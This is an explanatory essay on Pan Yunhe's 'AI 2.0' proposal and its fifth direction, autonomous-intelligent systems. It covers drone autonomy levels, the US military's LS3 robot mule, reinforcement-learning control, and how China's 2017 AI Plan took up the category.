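# Pan Yunhe on autonomous intelligent systems and unmanned systems in AI 2.0

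## Pan Yunhe, AI 2.0 and what counts as an autonomous system

"AI 2.0" is the Chinese computer scientist Pan Yunhe's name for a new stage of artificial intelligence, shaped by the internet, sensors, big data and new social demands. Pan (2016) described this stage in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, a paper published that December, and recommended five directions for Chinese research. One of them, autonomous-intelligent systems, covers machines of any form that act intelligently without step-by-step human control, such as driverless vehicles, drones, robots and automated factories. In July 2017, the Chinese government included much the same class of machines in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan), calling them "autonomous unmanned systems".

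According to the University of Macau's *Speaker Profile*, Pan, who publishes in English as Yunhe Pan, graduated in architecture from Tongji University in Shanghai in 1970, took a master's degree in computer science at Zhejiang University in 1981, and stayed there as a professor, serving as the university's president from 1995 to 2006. He became known for his work in intelligent computer-aided design and computer art, fields he helped to found in China. The Chinese Academy of Engineering elected him a member in 1997, and he was its executive vice-president from 2006 to 2014.

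AI 2.0 was the subject of one of the Academy's consulting projects, "Strategic Research on Artificial Intelligence 2.0 in China". Springer published the project's book, Pan's *Research on the Fundamentals and Applications of the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2026. According to the publisher's note, Pan proposed and led the project and played a pivotal role in drafting the 2017 Plan. He also chairs the national committee of strategic advisers on new-generation AI, so he is clearly close to policy, even if the publisher's note is flattering.

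### What Pan meant by AI 2.0

Pan defines AI 2.0 as a new generation of AI "based on the new information environment and new development goals", without mentioning any algorithm. He considers this stage new mostly because of four changes outside AI.

The information environment has changed because phones, sensor networks, connected vehicles and wearable devices now record and link much of what people do. Pan describes this as a move from two "spaces", the physical world and human society, to three, with cyberspace as the third. Academic curiosity used to drive the research, but cities, hospitals, factories, carmakers and logistics firms now create demand for it. The early goal was for a computer to simulate human intelligence, whereas Pan sees the field turning to systems that combine people with machines, to crowds organised over networks, and to very large systems such as an "intelligent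 city". Finally, data now arrive in far greater quantities and in mixed forms (images, sound, sensor readings, text), so a test of machine intelligence conducted in written symbols, as Alan Turing's was, is no longer enough.

Pan thought that machines might surpass people in specialised fields, but that general machine intelligence beyond the human level was unlikely within 60 years. He wrote this nine months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Ten years later, 60 years looks far too long, but the forecast helps to explain the change in goals and why he put much more weight on people and machines working together than on building an artificial person.

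His five directions are these:

- Big-data-based intelligence turns large collections of data into usable knowledge, and that knowledge into intelligent behaviour.
- Internet crowd intelligence organises many people and machines online to solve problems together, as in EyeWire, a game in which 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries helped to map nerve cells in the retina.
- Cross-media intelligence combines language, vision and sound, so that a machine can recognise and reason about its surroundings from all of them at once.
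- Hybrid-augmented intelligence joins people and machines in one system that performs better than either alone, with exoskeletons and robot-assisted surgery among the examples.
- Autonomous-intelligent systems extend research on robots to intelligent machinery of every kind, including vehicles and whole factories.

The five directions overlap, so they are better read as headings for organising research than as a classification of machines. A driverless car needs cross-media perception, learns from big data, and may share control with its driver. Pan lists "intelligent-driving vehicles" under hybrid-augmented intelligence and unmanned vehicles under autonomous systems, and he lists robotics under both.

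AI 2.0 was also partly aspirational. A month later, Pan (2017) introduced a journal issue on the subject with *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, which described the next generation as "more explainable, robust, open, and general", and as a union of machine learning from data with guidance from human knowledge. The deep-learning systems of the time mostly lacked these qualities, and Pan had acknowledged in the 2016 paper that deep models were hard to explain and to generalise.

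### Three setbacks and the lesson Pan drew

Pan supports his emphasis on surroundings by pointing to AI's past failures. He says the field suffered three major setbacks in 60 years: a damning British report in 1973, Japan's failed attempt to build an intelligent computer, and a failed American attempt to write down all of common sense.

The British report has the most to do with robots. The Science Research Council, which paid for much of Britain's university research, asked the Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and four replies. Lighthill sorted the field into three kinds of work. Advanced automation aimed to replace people in particular practical tasks, and computer models of the nervous system aimed to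 explain brains. He thought both had respectable results, though fewer than researchers had promised. The third kind, "Building Robots", lay between these two and was supposed to give them ideas, but he found the disappointment much deeper there. Laboratories needed large amounts of computer time just to tell everyday objects apart, and even the coordination of eye and hand that an octopus can learn had proved very hard to engineer.

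Pan's summary is harsher than Lighthill's report. Pan writes that Lighthill concluded robot research had no value and "should therefore be cancelled". Lighthill made no "detailed costed recommendations", but predicted that the work would lose funding as it lost prestige. He also used "robot" narrowly, to mean a device that mimics human functions without doing a useful job in a person's place. The American computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that this definition would exclude the industrial robots already used in factories. Lighthill expected robots for practical tasks such as engineering assembly to survive as part of automation. His report therefore favoured machines that do useful work over machines that imitate people. Pan expressed a similar preference in 2016, when he argued for moving on from robots modelled on living things.

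Even so, Lighthill's survey led the British academic establishment, including AI's main funder, to lose confidence in the field for almost a decade.

The second setback began in 1982, when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the fifth-generation computer project. By Pan's account, the ministry wanted a machine with 1,000 processing units working in parallel that could draw inferences from a billion units of information and eventually listen and speak. By 1992 it had spent $850 million without solving the key technical problems. The project advanced concurrent logic programming, in which many processors work through logical rules at the same time, but it failed commercially. Pan concludes that ideas and software should lead AI, with hardware in support.

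Cyc, the third, started in 1984 as an effort to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand so that it could reason with that knowledge as people do. Pan places the project at Stanford University, where its founder, Douglas Lenat, had taught, but Lenat began it at an industry research consortium in Austin, Texas. Pan thinks search engines and big data overtook this hand-built encyclopedia by the end of the 1990s, and he concludes that a machine has to gather knowledge from its environment automatically.

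He concludes from the three cases that AI fails when it does not fit the information environment of its day. Both research and the information environment, with the social goals that come with it, push the field forward, but the environment "always has the stronger driving force".

Cyc fits this rule well. Its builders typed in facts by hand while the web was filling up with text that machines could search. The Japanese project fits less neatly, since Pan's diagnosis there concerns the balance of hardware and software. Lighthill's report fits least well. Pan says only that AI was still in its infancy, while Lighthill himself blamed the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must consider grows explosively with its store of knowledge. One could defend Pan's reading with another of Lighthill's findings, that programs worked only when programmers had put in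 a great deal of detailed knowledge about the problem. Such knowledge was scarce and hard to obtain in 1972, and by 2016 sensors and networks were producing its raw material in bulk. But Pan does not make that argument, and three cases picked in hindsight could not establish a rule about what "always" drives a field.

The idea has a fairly concrete meaning, though, for machines that move about in the world. A vehicle or drone can respond only to information from its sensors and data links, which had become much better and more common. An autonomous machine differs from an automatic one in how it uses that information.

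### Unmanned, automatic and autonomous

Pan gives examples of autonomous-intelligent systems but never defines them, and in one passage he calls the machines "automated". Fuller definitions came from colleagues. In January 2017 he introduced an issue of *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering* that contained six reviews and five research papers on AI 2.0. Pan co-wrote the review on big data. Nine other researchers, from Tsinghua, Zhejiang and Beihang universities and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote the review of his fifth direction, *Current trends in the development of intelligent unmanned autonomous systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2017; the 2017 Survey). The journal received their manuscript in October 2016, before Pan's paper came out, so they were working alongside him rather than commenting on a finished text.

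They define their subject as man-made systems that can carry out operations or management "without human intervention". An unmanned system does not necessarily meet this demanding standard, because somebody may still be controlling it from a distance even if nobody is on board or on the factory floor. European aviation law uses "unmanned" in this broad sense. According to the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2020), unmanned aircraft systems include remotely piloted aircraft as well as fully autonomous ones.

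The other two words, "automatic" and "autonomous", differ in who or what handles unforeseen events. EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020) describes an automatic drone as one that flies a route its operator set before take-off, with a remote pilot ready to step in if something happens that the program does not cover. An autonomous drone must handle such events itself and fly safely without a pilot.

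McCarthy had described this difference decades earlier. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft, built with classical control engineering, that landed more reliably than human pilots. McCarthy replied that the system didn't need AI because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position and the runway was straight and guaranteed to be clear. A machine landing on an unprepared dirt strip with no radio aids would have to find the strip by sight, tell it from a road, and allow for cows, potholes and mud. It would have to handle the surprises that engineers remove from a runway in advance. McCarthy thought that driving a car in ordinary surroundings would be harder still.

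Zhang and colleagues turn the distinction into a three-level scale for drones: remote control, automatic control and autonomous control. (The US Department of Defense had used a ten-level scale in 2005.) They judged that most drones of the time had reached the middle level. Such a drone could hold its altitude, speed, position and flight path by itself, but they did not count this as autonomy because engineers had programmed all of the behaviour beforehand. Their example of the top level is a drone that leaves its planned path when the risk of collision rises and returns to it when the danger has passed.

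Suppose an operator wants photographs of a row of electricity pylons, and a helicopter comes too close to the drone halfway along the row. Under remote control, a pilot on the ground steers the drone throughout, notices the helicopter and turns away. Under automatic control, the drone flies through a list of points loaded by the operator and corrects its course when the wind pushes it aside. It can't detect the helicopter, so it keeps flying towards it unless somebody takes over. An autonomous drone follows the same line until its sensors detect the helicopter. Its computer then compares the two courses, finds a higher risk of collision, and works out a new height or heading. The drone leaves the line, continues to track the helicopter, and rejoins the line once the way is clear.

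The operator could have drawn the automatic drone's whole flight on a map before take-off, but not the autonomous drone's, because its detour depends on where the helicopter happens to be. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect autonomous drones to be distinguished by "some flight uncertainties", along with better safety and flexibility. The uncertainty also leads to stricter regulation. EASA allows automatic drones in all its categories of flight but bars autonomous ones from the "open" category, which is for low-risk flights, because the checks there are too light to verify that an autonomous drone meets the technical requirements.

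The boundary between the two upper levels is less clear than it appears in the example, because engineers also program collision avoidance. A drone with the single rule "stop if anything comes within ten metres" could be put on either level, because it responds to an unplanned event but its designers fixed the response in advance. Zhang and colleagues place most drones at the automatic level, although they report that advanced civilian drones could already detect and avoid obstacles in real time. The scale therefore works better for single functions than for whole machines, since the same drone may be autonomous in dodging a helicopter and automatic in photographing pylons.

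It also leaves open how much a person still does, which the 2017 Survey describes with a second set of terms. With a "man in the loop", the drone cannot operate unless a person takes part. With a "man on the loop", it carries out a preset program while a person watches for trouble. With a "man off the loop", a person still assigns the task, as a commander would, but no longer monitors the flight. The drone in the example works out its own route around the helicopter, but the operator gave it the task of photographing the pylons.

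## The 2016 argument and the 2017 technical survey

Pan spends barely a dozen sentences of the 2016 paper on autonomous-intelligent systems. He builds his case for them on a contrast with bionic robots, whose bodies copy a human or an animal. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Engineers have pursued bionic robots since AI began, but most of these robots failed when people tried to use them.
2. The US military, for example, tried out a four-legged "mechanical mule" and then returned to developing unmanned combat vehicles.
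3. Meanwhile, unmanned aircraft and vehicles developed quickly and far surpassed robotics.
4. Making mechanical equipment intelligent is "more effective, easy, and economical".
5. Research should therefore widen from robots to autonomous machinery of every kind, and it is particularly important for Chinese manufacturing to grasp this trend.

Pan calls for research on the technology of such systems, their architecture (how the parts fit together), shared platforms and design standards. He lists uses in unmanned vehicles, service equipment, robotics, aided education and intelligent factories.

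Robotics is still on that list, so Pan wants to widen the field without abandoning robots. His argument for that hardly needs the failure of bionic robots, since driverless cars and automated factories could deserve research money even if walking robots had been a great success. The failures matter more for deciding what to spend less on, which Pan doesn't discuss.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which has the least support. Pan gives no costs and does not count the bionic robots or their failures. The claim is still plausible. A four-wheeled vehicle stays upright without computer control, so its designers can concentrate on sensing and steering, while the designers of a two-legged robot must first keep it from falling over.

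A 2015 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, would have been a better example for Pan than the mule. DARPA wanted humanoid robots that could drive a vehicle, clear rubble from a doorway, climb a ladder and break through a wall with power tools. Hsu reports in *Walking Military Robots Stumble Toward the Future* that the two-legged robots had trouble keeping their balance and that the contest fell far short of those goals. But the tasks also explain why engineers keep trying, since people design ladders, doorways and tools for human bodies, and a machine on wheels can't climb a ladder.

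### Why the US military dropped its mule

Pan doesn't name the mule, but his description fits the Legged Squad Support System, or LS3, which Boston Dynamics began building before Google bought the robotics company in 2013. DARPA began the five-year, $54 million project in September 2009, according to *Robot to Serve as Future Military's 'Pack Mule'* from DVIDS, the US military's media service. The aim was to lighten soldiers' loads, which Hsu reports easily exceed 100 pounds and sometimes reach 170.

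The robot walked fairly well. DARPA's *LS3 Pack Mule* credits it with carrying 400 pounds and following a squad over rugged ground, and Marines took it on field exercises at the end of a two-year test cycle. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory (2013) described it as able to cross terrain that wheeled and tracked vehicles cannot. Both organisations were describing their own project, but the Marines' later complaints were mostly not about how it walked.

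The Marines shelved LS3 in December 2015. According to the reporting summarised in *Marine Corps Powers Down Robotic Mule* (2015), its petrol engine was too noisy, and officials struggled to work out how to maintain it in the field or fit it into ordinary patrols. A spokesman quoted in Fortune's *Google robots too noisy for war* (2015) called it "a loud robot that's going to give away their position". Marc Raibert, the founder of Boston Dynamics, replied that LS3 was about as quiet as a car or a Humvee.

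Legs may still have been indirectly to blame. Boston Dynamics also had a smaller electric robot, Spot, which was much quieter. But Hsu notes that it carried only about 40 pounds and couldn't follow troops by itself as LS3 could, and the Marines put it into storage too. So the company had no walking robot that was both quiet and strong. On firm ground, rolling takes less power than walking, so a wheeled carrier would probably have been easier to make quiet, but it would have been less useful on the slopes and broken ground where the Marines wanted a robotic mule.

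Pan's account of what came next is only partly right. By 2017, the US Army did want vehicles, but as carriers rather than for combat. *Army Revamps Strategy to Acquire Robotic Mules* (2017), from the defence information centre DSIAC, reports that the Army planned to buy 20 for a year-long trial, each able to carry 1,000 pounds and cover 60 miles within 72 hours, at a target price of $100,000. The Army had also failed with wheeled robots, and that example could have been used to argue for legs. It had spent years on a six-wheeled family, also called MULE, and in July 2011 it cancelled the last of them, an armed version, over concerns about mobility.

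Pan's colleagues had better evidence for his first step. In their survey of autonomous systems, Zhang and colleagues report that engineers had built robotic fish, crabs, snakes and turtles, but that most had found no application because they weren't capable enough. They drew a different lesson from Pan's, expecting new materials, energy sources and sensors to make such robots useful, and hoping that marine robots would one day move as swiftly as fish. Interest in bodies modelled on living things has continued. The same journal, under a new name, has since published *A comprehensive review on humanoid robots* by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026).

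### The border with hybrid-augmented intelligence

Pan lists aided education, robotics and driving under both autonomous systems and hybrid-augmented intelligence. A simple way to separate the two directions would be by whether a person takes part while the machine is working. A surgeon's robot would then be hybrid, a driverless taxi would be autonomous, and a car that sometimes hands control back to its driver would move between the two.

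The specialists did not keep to that distinction. Zheng Nanning, a colleague Pan thanks in his paper, co-wrote the main account of the hybrid direction, *Hybrid-augmented intelligence* (Zheng, Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2017). It describes two forms of hybrid intelligence, one that keeps a person in the loop and one that builds a model of human cognition into a machine-learning system. The paper discusses autonomous driving as an application of a learning method of the second kind. On this account, a car with nobody at the wheel could count as hybrid because its software imitates human reasoning. A single driverless-car project could therefore fit under either the hybrid or the autonomous heading, which makes it hard to tell how much work belongs to Pan's fifth direction.

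### What Pan left out

The passages on autonomous systems contain nothing about accidents, liability, weapons or loss of control. Pan's introduction quotes a warning that AI "could spell the end of the human race", but he uses it to show how much attention the field was getting. Unmanned combat vehicles appear only as evidence about engineering. Pan does list safe driving among the problems AI could help solve, and he recommends international cooperation on the "appropriate development" of AI in general.

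This is a serious gap in a proposal for machines that act without step-by-step control, because a faulty vehicle can kill someone before anyone can intervene. Zhang and colleagues come closer to the subject, but they treat it as an engineering problem. They list reliability and assessment methods among the unsolved problems of driverless vehicles, and they want designers of space robots to protect the astronauts working alongside them. They call military drones "a kind of weapon" but discuss the drones' growing autonomy purely as technical progress.

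### From perception to control

Pan had said what kind of machine he wanted but very little about how it would work. Zhang and colleagues supplied much of the missing detail. They divided the technology of unmanned autonomous systems into seven areas: the AI techniques that the machines share, and six kinds of machine. These are unmanned vehicles, drones, service robots, space robots, marine robots, and unmanned workshops or "intelligent plants".

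The shared techniques cover perception, which turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, and control, which uses that description to choose what to do.

They rely on convolutional neural networks for vision. A small grid of numbers, called a kernel, slides across the image, and at each position the network multiplies the pixels under it by its numbers and adds up the results. One kernel might give high totals at vertical edges, another at patches of red. The totals form a "feature map" of where the pattern occurs. A pooling layer then shrinks the map by keeping only the largest or the average value in each small area. Further layers repeat the process on the maps, so the network can pick out edges, then wheels, then whole cars. Because the network applies each kernel to the entire image, it has far fewer numbers to learn and is less likely to memorise its training pictures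 instead of learning what they have in common.

In his editorial for the journal issue that contained the survey, Pan describes a method from another paper in the issue. The method combines camera images with laser scans and map data so that a robotic car can locate itself and detect obstacles.

For control, Zhang and colleagues turn to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It has five basic terms:

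- The state, *s*, is the situation in which the machine finds itself.
- An action, *a*, is something it can do in that situation.
- The reward is a number that it receives after each action, under rules that its designers set.
- The policy, *π*, is its rule for choosing actions in each state.
- *Q(s, a)* is the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and chooses well from then on.

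Suppose a car comes up behind a parked van. Its designers award 1 point for every second in which it moves forward, nothing for a second of braking or waiting, and −100 for a crash, and they count only the next five seconds. The car has three options:

- It can keep going. It earns 1 point in the first second and then hits the van, so *Q* = 1 − 100 = −99.
- It can brake. It earns nothing for two seconds, until the next lane is certainly clear, and then 3 points as it passes the van, so *Q* = 3.
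- It can change lanes at once. If the lane is clear, *Q* = 5. If there is a 5% chance of an immediate crash with a car in that lane, *Q* = 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × (−100) = −0.25.

If the car always takes the action with the highest *Q*, it changes lanes when the way is clear and brakes when that is uncertain. Continuing ahead earns an immediate point but has by far the lowest *Q*, because *Q* includes what happens later. The choice between changing lanes and braking depends on what the sensors detect in the next lane, so perception affects control.

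The program starts with guesses for these values and improves them by trial and error. After each action, it moves its estimate of *Q(s, a)* towards *r* + max *Q(s′, a′)*, where *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new state, and the second term is the value of the best action available there. Most versions also give distant rewards slightly less weight than immediate ones. Real traffic produces too many states to list in a table, so a deep Q-network uses a neural network to estimate the values.

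The method has a known tendency to overrate the program's options, because the highest of several uncertain estimates is often too high. Zhang and colleagues point to the double Q-network as a way to reduce this error. They also point to deep deterministic policy gradient, a method for controls that vary continuously, such as a steering angle.

They were describing a promising combination more than an established way to build vehicles. A car cannot acceptably learn by trial and error on a public road, as a program can in a game, so it would have to do most of its learning in simulation. Their most striking example of success with reinforcement learning is AlphaGo, and they name no road vehicle that had learned to drive this way. The methods have also changed since then. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, give a key role to large language models and to models that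 handle several kinds of data.

### The machines as they stood in 2016

Zhang and colleagues supply some of the figures on vehicles that Pan's third step lacked. American forces had used about 8,000 unmanned ground vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan, and by September 2010 these had carried out 125,000 tasks, including finding and removing roadside bombs. Google had tested its driverless cars over 1.4 million miles. In China, the National University of Defense Technology had built a self-driving Hongqi saloon that ran at 130 km/h on the motorway and could overtake, and the country's main science foundation had held seven driverless-car contests between 2008 and 2015.

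These figures show that unmanned vehicles were useful, but they are weaker evidence of autonomy. Soldiers steered most of the bomb-disposal robots by remote control, and the 780 million miles of Tesla data that Zhang and colleagues count came from cars with drivers at the wheel. They also write that Google had put its driverless car on sale in California, which it never did, and a page later they describe the car as still in road tests. Their list of unsolved problems is more realistic: real-time awareness of the surroundings, decision-making, high-speed control, precise maps, assessment methods, and reliability.

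Zhang and colleagues considered military drones more advanced in general but thought that civilian ones had overtaken them in some kinds of autonomy. The best-known military models, such as the Predator and the Global Hawk, could take off, land and follow a route by themselves, and some could partly adapt to faults. They could not plan their own routes, make decisions or cooperate. Some advanced civilian drones could avoid obstacles, fly in formation and work together.

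The comparison is a little unfair to the military side because it relies on an old rating. Zhang and colleagues put military drones below level 3 on the Pentagon's ten-level scale, but they took that rating from a 2005 document, which was 11 years old when they submitted their survey. They predicted that drones would reach level 7 or 8 by 2020 and level 9 or 10 by 2030, but did not explain either date. To reach those levels, drones would have to plan their own paths, then break a complex mission into tasks, and finally cooperate in swarms.

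Zhang and colleagues' category of service robots included the Roomba vacuum cleaner, a camera in a capsule that patients swallow, a bed that turns into a wheelchair, surgical robots, and Apple's voice assistant Siri. Boston Dynamics' SpotMini, a four-legged robot for the home, had loaded a dishwasher, but only in the laboratory. A surgeon operates the da Vinci surgical robot throughout, so it doesn't fit their own definition, which rules out human intervention. They wrote more about research directions for service robots (soft materials, better sensing and chips, and safety around people) than about specific obstacles.

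The space robots that Zhang and colleagues surveyed mostly inspect, grasp, refuel or repair satellites. The United States, Germany and Japan had run 21 such projects between them, 12 of which had reached demonstration in orbit. A Japanese mission had been the first to grasp an object autonomously. Canada had specialised in large robot arms for the space shuttle and the space station. It remained hard to service "non-cooperative" satellites, which offer a robot no help in approaching or gripping them, and to control a robot from Earth with long signal delays. Zhang and colleagues expected control to become semi-autonomous before fully autonomous.

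Underwater robots with and without a cable to an operator had both existed since the late 1950s. Operators used the cabled ones for precise local work and sent the autonomous ones on long surveys. Limits in AI, control and sensing had held back the autonomous robots, so some engineers built hybrids. One Chinese robot followed a program beneath the Arctic ice until it found something of interest, and then an operator took over through an optical fibre. Teams of marine robots were further from practical use. They communicate by sound, which fades and arrives late, and even keeping formation was still being studied in academic research. Mine detection, a typical task for the US Navy's underwater robots, also had many unsolved problems.

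Pan was most concerned with factories, and noted that sales of industrial robots in China had risen by 54% in 2014, to 56,000. Zhang and colleagues described a plant in which computer-controlled robots, machine tools, driverless trucks and automated warehouses would do all the work, but they gave no existing example. They argued that China, unlike the older industrial countries, was industrialising and computerising at the same time and did not need to finish one first.

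Zhang and colleagues discussed standards, which Pan had also asked for, at greater length than any other obstacle. A driverless truck from one supplier can bring parts to another supplier's robot only if the two machines exchange data in a form that both can use. American, German and Chinese bodies had each published a different model of how the standards for such a factory should fit together. Zhang and colleagues wanted a general model to link the three, so that a manufacturer could adopt one framework as a whole.

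## How the state adopted the idea, 2017 to 2020

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the 2017 Plan on 20 July 2017, seven months after Pan's paper and six months after the 2017 Survey. Three weeks earlier, on 29 June, Pan spoke about the new generation of AI at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin (Liu, *How does AI reshape the world?*, 2017). On the same day, the science minister, Wan Gang, announced that a national strategy running to 2030 would come out soon (Ma and Zhang, *China intending to take lead with national AI plan*, 2017).

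Under the strategy, Chinese AI was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, and some of it was to lead the world by 2025. By 2030 China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

### Where autonomous systems appear in the 2017 Plan

In the opening pages of the Plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council named five subjects as the focus of AI development. These were Pan's five directions with slightly different labels, and the label of the fifth, "autonomous intelligent systems", was almost exactly his. The State Council wanted "important progress" in all five by 2020, but did not explain how to measure it. For 2030 it wanted "major breakthroughs" in several fields, and gave autonomous, hybrid, swarm and brain-inspired intelligence as examples. The examples no longer included big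 data or cross-media intelligence.

The research programme then deals with autonomous machines at three levels: theory, technology and test platforms.

The theory is mostly about coordination. The State Council asked for research on how autonomous unmanned systems can sense and interact together, how to control them jointly and improve their decisions, and how people, machines and objects can work together using shared knowledge. In a factory, for example, a driverless truck and a robot arm need the same information about which part is arriving and where the arm should pick it up, and a worker has to be able to step in.

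The technology section lists self-driving cars, ships and trains; service, space, marine and polar robots; and unmanned workshops. It also covers operating systems for autonomous machines, and computer vision that lets robots and mechanical arms find their way and recognise things in complicated surroundings. The Chinese original, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), begins the list with an important item, the autonomous control of drones. The English version translates this as "unmanned autonomous control", which leaves out the drones.

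Pan had asked for shared platforms, and the State Council ordered them for nearly the same list of machines. It wanted an open, modular environment that engineers could rearrange to develop and test different autonomous systems.

| Kind of machine | Pan's 2016 paper | 2017 Survey | 2017 Plan, research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drones | In his argument, but not in his list of uses | Yes | Yes |
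| Ships and trains | No | No separate area | Yes |
| Service robots | "Service equipment", and robotics in general | Yes | Yes |
| Space robots | No | Yes | Yes |
| Marine robots | No | Yes | Yes |
| Polar robots | No | No separate area | Yes |
| Factories | Intelligent factories | Unmanned workshops or intelligent plants | Unmanned workshops or intelligent factories |
| Aided education | Yes | No separate area | Under hybrid-augmented intelligence |

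The Plan is closer to the Survey than to Pan's own list. The Plan and the Survey both include space and marine robots. Pan's 2017 editorial gives the Survey's last area as "unmanned workshops/intelligent plants", and the Plan has the same rather unusual pair of terms, also joined by a slash.

The passages on industry split the single category again, with robots under one heading and self-driving cars, trains, drones and unmanned ships under another. For robots, the State Council wanted better core components, common interface standards and safety rules, large-scale use of industrial and service robots, and sales abroad. For the vehicles, it wanted a Chinese technology platform for automated driving, trials of shared self-driving cars, testing services for drones and ships, and better management of the airspace and waters they would use. It thought China already had an advantage in drones,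 while robots and smart cars were still emerging fields.

The State Council adopted Pan's broad category but left out his case against bionic robots, and it did not shift money away from robots. A separate national research programme on intelligent robots was one of six that began in 2017, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *国家重点研发计划 2017 年度实施情况*, a report on that year's state research programmes.

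### How much the Plan owes to Pan

The five directions are the best evidence that the Plan drew on AI 2.0. It is hard to believe that two groups in the same country independently chose the same five headings within a year, although any government planning for AI in 2017 would have mentioned driverless cars. The match does not show who wrote the passages, because Pan's work, the Survey and the Plan could all have drawn on the Academy's project papers, and the State Council did not name the Plan's drafters.

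The evidence for Pan's personal role comes mostly from people close to him. One source is his publisher's note. Another is *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2020), which Pan co-wrote and which thanks the Academy's AI 2.0 project. The paper describes its authors as experts "involved in various stages of the plan", which could mean writing the Plan, commenting on drafts or helping to carry it out.

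His official posts are better documented, but the main ones came after the Plan. On 15 November 2017, nearly four months after its release, the science ministry announced a committee of 27 strategic advisers headed by Pan, according to Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. Its members included Wu Cheng, a co-author of the 2017 Survey; Zheng Nanning, who had co-written the main paper on hybrid-augmented intelligence; and five people from industry. The Ministry of Education (2018) also listed Pan as head of its AI advisory group. These appointments show that ministries trusted him to advise on carrying out the policy, but not that he wrote it. Murphy found press reports of only two events that the whole strategic committee had attended.

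On 18 May 2016, seven months before Pan's paper came out, China's economic planning agency issued a three-year plan for AI under the "Internet Plus" campaign. The date comes from the Jamestown Foundation's *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has an English version of the plan, titled *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*.

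The 2016 plan already covered most of the machines. Officials wanted self-driving technology to mature gradually, alongside nearer-term products such as adaptive cruise control and automatic parking. They also wanted drones and unmanned boats for logistics, farming, surveying, power-line inspection and rescue, and robots for factories, disasters, hospitals and homes. Unmanned ships are not on Pan's list and were not a separate area in the Survey, so they may well have come into the 2017 Plan from the 2016 one.

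The Chinese government has funded research relevant to unmanned systems since the early 2000s, through two national science programmes, according to *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Kania, 2017). China would almost certainly have paid for driverless cars, drones and robots without Pan.

The 2016 plan, however, did not include the five directions or a single category for all these machines. Its "unmanned systems" were mainly drones and boats, while cars and robots had separate projects. The 2017 Plan put them all under one research heading, with a common theory and common test platforms. AI 2.0 therefore probably influenced how the state organised its research more than which machines it wanted.

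The Plan seems to have influenced Pan's wording in turn. He had written of a move from robots to autonomous-intelligent systems. *人工智能的回顾与展望* (Wu, Yang et al., 2018), a review of AI research that he co-wrote, instead describes a move from robots to "autonomous unmanned systems" (自主无人系统), the term used in the Plan's research sections.

### Law, liability and the armed forces

The State Council addressed several matters that Pan had left out. It asked for faster work on safety rules for particular uses of AI, especially automated driving and service robots, because these were closer to practical use. It also called for lawyers to study civil and criminal responsibility and for a system to trace what had happened and hold someone to account.

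Autonomy makes these questions harder. If an automatic drone hits somebody on a route that its operator drew, an investigator can start with the operator, but an autonomous drone may hit somebody on a detour it worked out itself. The fault might then lie with the company that wrote the software, the maker of a sensor, or an operator who sent the drone out in bad weather. A court could hardly tell which of them was at fault without a record of what the drone detected and how it responded.

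The State Council also proposed two layers of supervision, one to hold designers responsible for their designs and another to monitor the products in use. It called for emergency plans for complicated situations, safety tests for AI algorithms, and international research on "robot alienation" (机器人异化), a term it did not explain.

This was an advance on Pan's paper, but the Plan only gave instructions to study who should pay after a crash and to draft laws later. The State Council expected early regulations in some fields by 2020 and the beginnings of a legal system for AI by 2025, but it wanted companies to put the machines to use throughout that period.

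The State Council wanted the armed forces and civilian organisations to share all the research platforms, including those for autonomous unmanned systems, subject to the relevant regulations. A site built to test delivery drones could therefore also serve the army. In a separate section, the State Council called for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. It also encouraged strong civilian research teams to take on defence projects, and wanted useful military technology to be used in civilian products.

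Kania testified to a US congressional commission about China's military unmanned systems in February 2017, five months before the Plan came out. She reported that all four services of the People's Liberation Army already had drones, mostly small ones for reconnaissance and similar work. She thought that Chinese drones still had problems with engines, data links and sensors. Ground vehicles were at an earlier stage. The army had tested a small one in 2015 and held a competition in 2016 in which unmanned vehicles attempted tasks such as battlefield reconnaissance.

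Kania expected progress in AI to help the Chinese military move towards what its strategists call "intelligentised" warfare. One of her concerns was an attack by a swarm of cheap drones on an expensive target such as an aircraft carrier. She based her forecast on public sources and warned that the information about many systems was limited and often dubious.

Pan mentions none of these military aims in his case for autonomous systems. The armed forces also had their own advisers, including an expert group on intelligent unmanned systems under their commanding body, the Central Military Commission. Kania's evidence helps explain why the state wanted shared platforms, but it doesn't show that Pan's paper had a military purpose.

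### Product targets for 2020

In December 2017 the industry ministry turned part of the Plan into targets for products, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives in English. Its three-year action plan ran from 2018 to 2020, and three of its eight product groups were autonomous machines:

- For vehicles, the ministry wanted a reliable and secure computing platform that could support "highly autonomous driving".
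- For service robots, it wanted mass production of models for homes and public places. Robots for rehabilitation, care of elderly and disabled people, and disaster relief were to reach the prototype stage, with more than 20 demonstrations of their use.
- For consumer drones, it wanted obstacle detection in every direction, a stabiliser accurate to 0.005 degrees, and software that forces a drone to keep out of controlled airspace.

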